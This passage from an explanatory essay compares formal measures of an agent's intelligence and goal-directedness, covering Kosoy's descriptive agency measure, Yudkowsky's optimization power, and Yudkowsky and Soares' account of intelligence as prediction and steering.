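Kosoy has proposed a measure that needs no list and doesn't require anyone to know the agent's goal beforehand. It starts with the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in every situation, and looks for the goal and beliefs that make the policy seem most impressive. For each possible interpretation, one calculates:

score = length of the shortest program that does at least as well − bits needed to describe the goal − bits needed to describe the beliefs

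The agent's goal-directed intelligence is the highest score that any interpretation gives. Suppose an agent's own program is 1,500 bits long, and compare three interpretations with invented figures:

| Interpretation | Shortest program that does as well | Goal | Beliefs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wants paperclips | 1,100 bits | 40 bits | 60 bits | 1,000 |
| The agent wants to do exactly what it does | 1,500 bits | 1,500 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
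| A rock wants to stay where it is | 5 bits | 5 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

The middle row is there because any behavior is perfect for an agent that wants to behave in exactly that way. Kosoy's measure allows this interpretation but gives no credit for it, since describing the goal takes as many bits as describing the behavior. Yudkowsky's rule against inventing preferences works on the same principle.

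If we write programs at random, with shorter ones more likely, the chance of getting one that does at least as well as the paperclip maximizer is roughly one in 2^1,100. That is about 1,100 bits of optimization power, measured over policies instead of outcomes, with random programs as the baseline. Kosoy says that once the goal and beliefs are fixed, her measure is essentially the same as Yudkowsky's. She adds a penalty for the freedom to choose them.

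Looking at policies instead of outcomes helps with the coin. An AI that vaporizes the coin and then builds machinery around a star makes heads very slightly less likely than one that puts the coin in its pocket. Probably only a very complicated program could do as well, so the first AI can now get a high score. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether the principle of least action in physics is infinitely intelligent, because it always finds a better path than he could. The principle says, roughly, that moving bodies follow the path that makes a certain quantity as small as possible. It is not infinitely intelligent in Kosoy's measure, because a short program containing the equations of motion can compute the same paths.

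A short program could play perfect chess by searching through every possible game, though it would take far too long to run. If only the length of the program counts, a perfect chess player is therefore not very intelligent. Kosoy's first version also counts memory and the logarithm of computing time, so a search that takes 2^400 steps counts about as much as 400 bits of program. This makes perfect play impressive, but someone has to choose how much weight to give time relative to length.

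*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) contains Kosoy's later version, the algorithmic descriptive agency measure. Under this measure, AIXI's score is infinite, and a computable policy can't score more than about the length of its program. Switching reference machines changes scores by at most a constant. This is a major advantage over Legg and Hutter's measure, in which some choices of machine make AIXI score almost nothing. The constant may still matter when comparing two agents with similar scores.

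Kosoy writes that she knows little else about the measure's properties. She expects that most policies chosen at random would have low scores, but hasn't proved it. She also conjectured that a perfect agent's behavior would determine its goal almost completely, and later noted that this was false as stated but that another version might be true. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that calculating the measure would require searching through all utility functions and all universal Turing machines. It would also require knowing what the agent would do in every possible situation, which observation can never fully reveal. Kosoy's measure therefore does better than a list on criteria D and E, but it is even further from being a test.

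*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) has a more practical aim. It offers algorithms for measuring the extent to which we can see a system as optimizing a goal, rather than for identifying the goal, and these might eventually work on large neural networks. Goal-directedness differs from intelligence, since a simple device can be completely directed toward a simple goal.

### Predicting and steering

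Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, give a newer account in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, one of the book's online supplements, explains that they need a word for machines that are extremely good at both. An AI that did scientific research thousands of times faster than the best scientists would have the same effects on the world whether or not people considered it truly intelligent.

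Another supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, explains how to score predictions using the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. A forecaster who says there is an 80% chance of rain is surprised by 0.3 bits if it rains and 2.3 bits if it doesn't. If it rains on 80% of such days, the surprise averages 0.72 bits a day, compared with 1 bit for a forecaster who always says 50%. Developers train language models with the same kind of score.

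Optimization power measures steering with the same logarithm used to score predictions. A good predictor is rarely surprised by what happens, while a good steerer brings about outcomes that would have been surprising without it. Prediction is easier to test, because everyone can score a forecast against the same weather, whatever the forecaster wants. An operational test of prediction therefore conflicts much less with criterion D, and the tester only needs honest forecasts. Steering has no such common standard because agents want different outcomes, so all the problems with lists remain for tests of steering.

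A commenter on Taylor's post tried to combine both halves in one formula. It adds the number of bits an agent can foresee to the number it can steer, then subtracts penalties for memory use and for whatever still surprises the agent. The steering term is the amount of information that the agent's action gives about the next state of the world. This term measures influence rather than success. Suppose one person tosses a coin every evening to decide whether the hall light will be on, and another wants it on and always switches it on. The coin tosser's action gives 1 bit of information about the light. The other person's action gives none because it never varies, even though only that person reliably gets what they want.

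Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that prediction and steering blend together, because predicting the physical world well sometimes requires running experiments. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that a weather model that can run experiments will be more accurate than one that can't, but it still won't control the weather. The objection is correct about weather models. An agent could be excellent at prediction and poor at steering, or the reverse, so a single score for both would again need weights.

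The article also argues that markets both predict and steer, which would make them intelligent by this definition. Yudkowsky would probably not object, since he seriously asked in 2008 how smart a human economy is. It is harder to rank outcomes for a market, because its participants have conflicting preferences, and a change that makes some of them richer may make others poorer. Without a single ranking, we can't measure in bits how well a market steers, though we can still score its predictions about next year's oil price.
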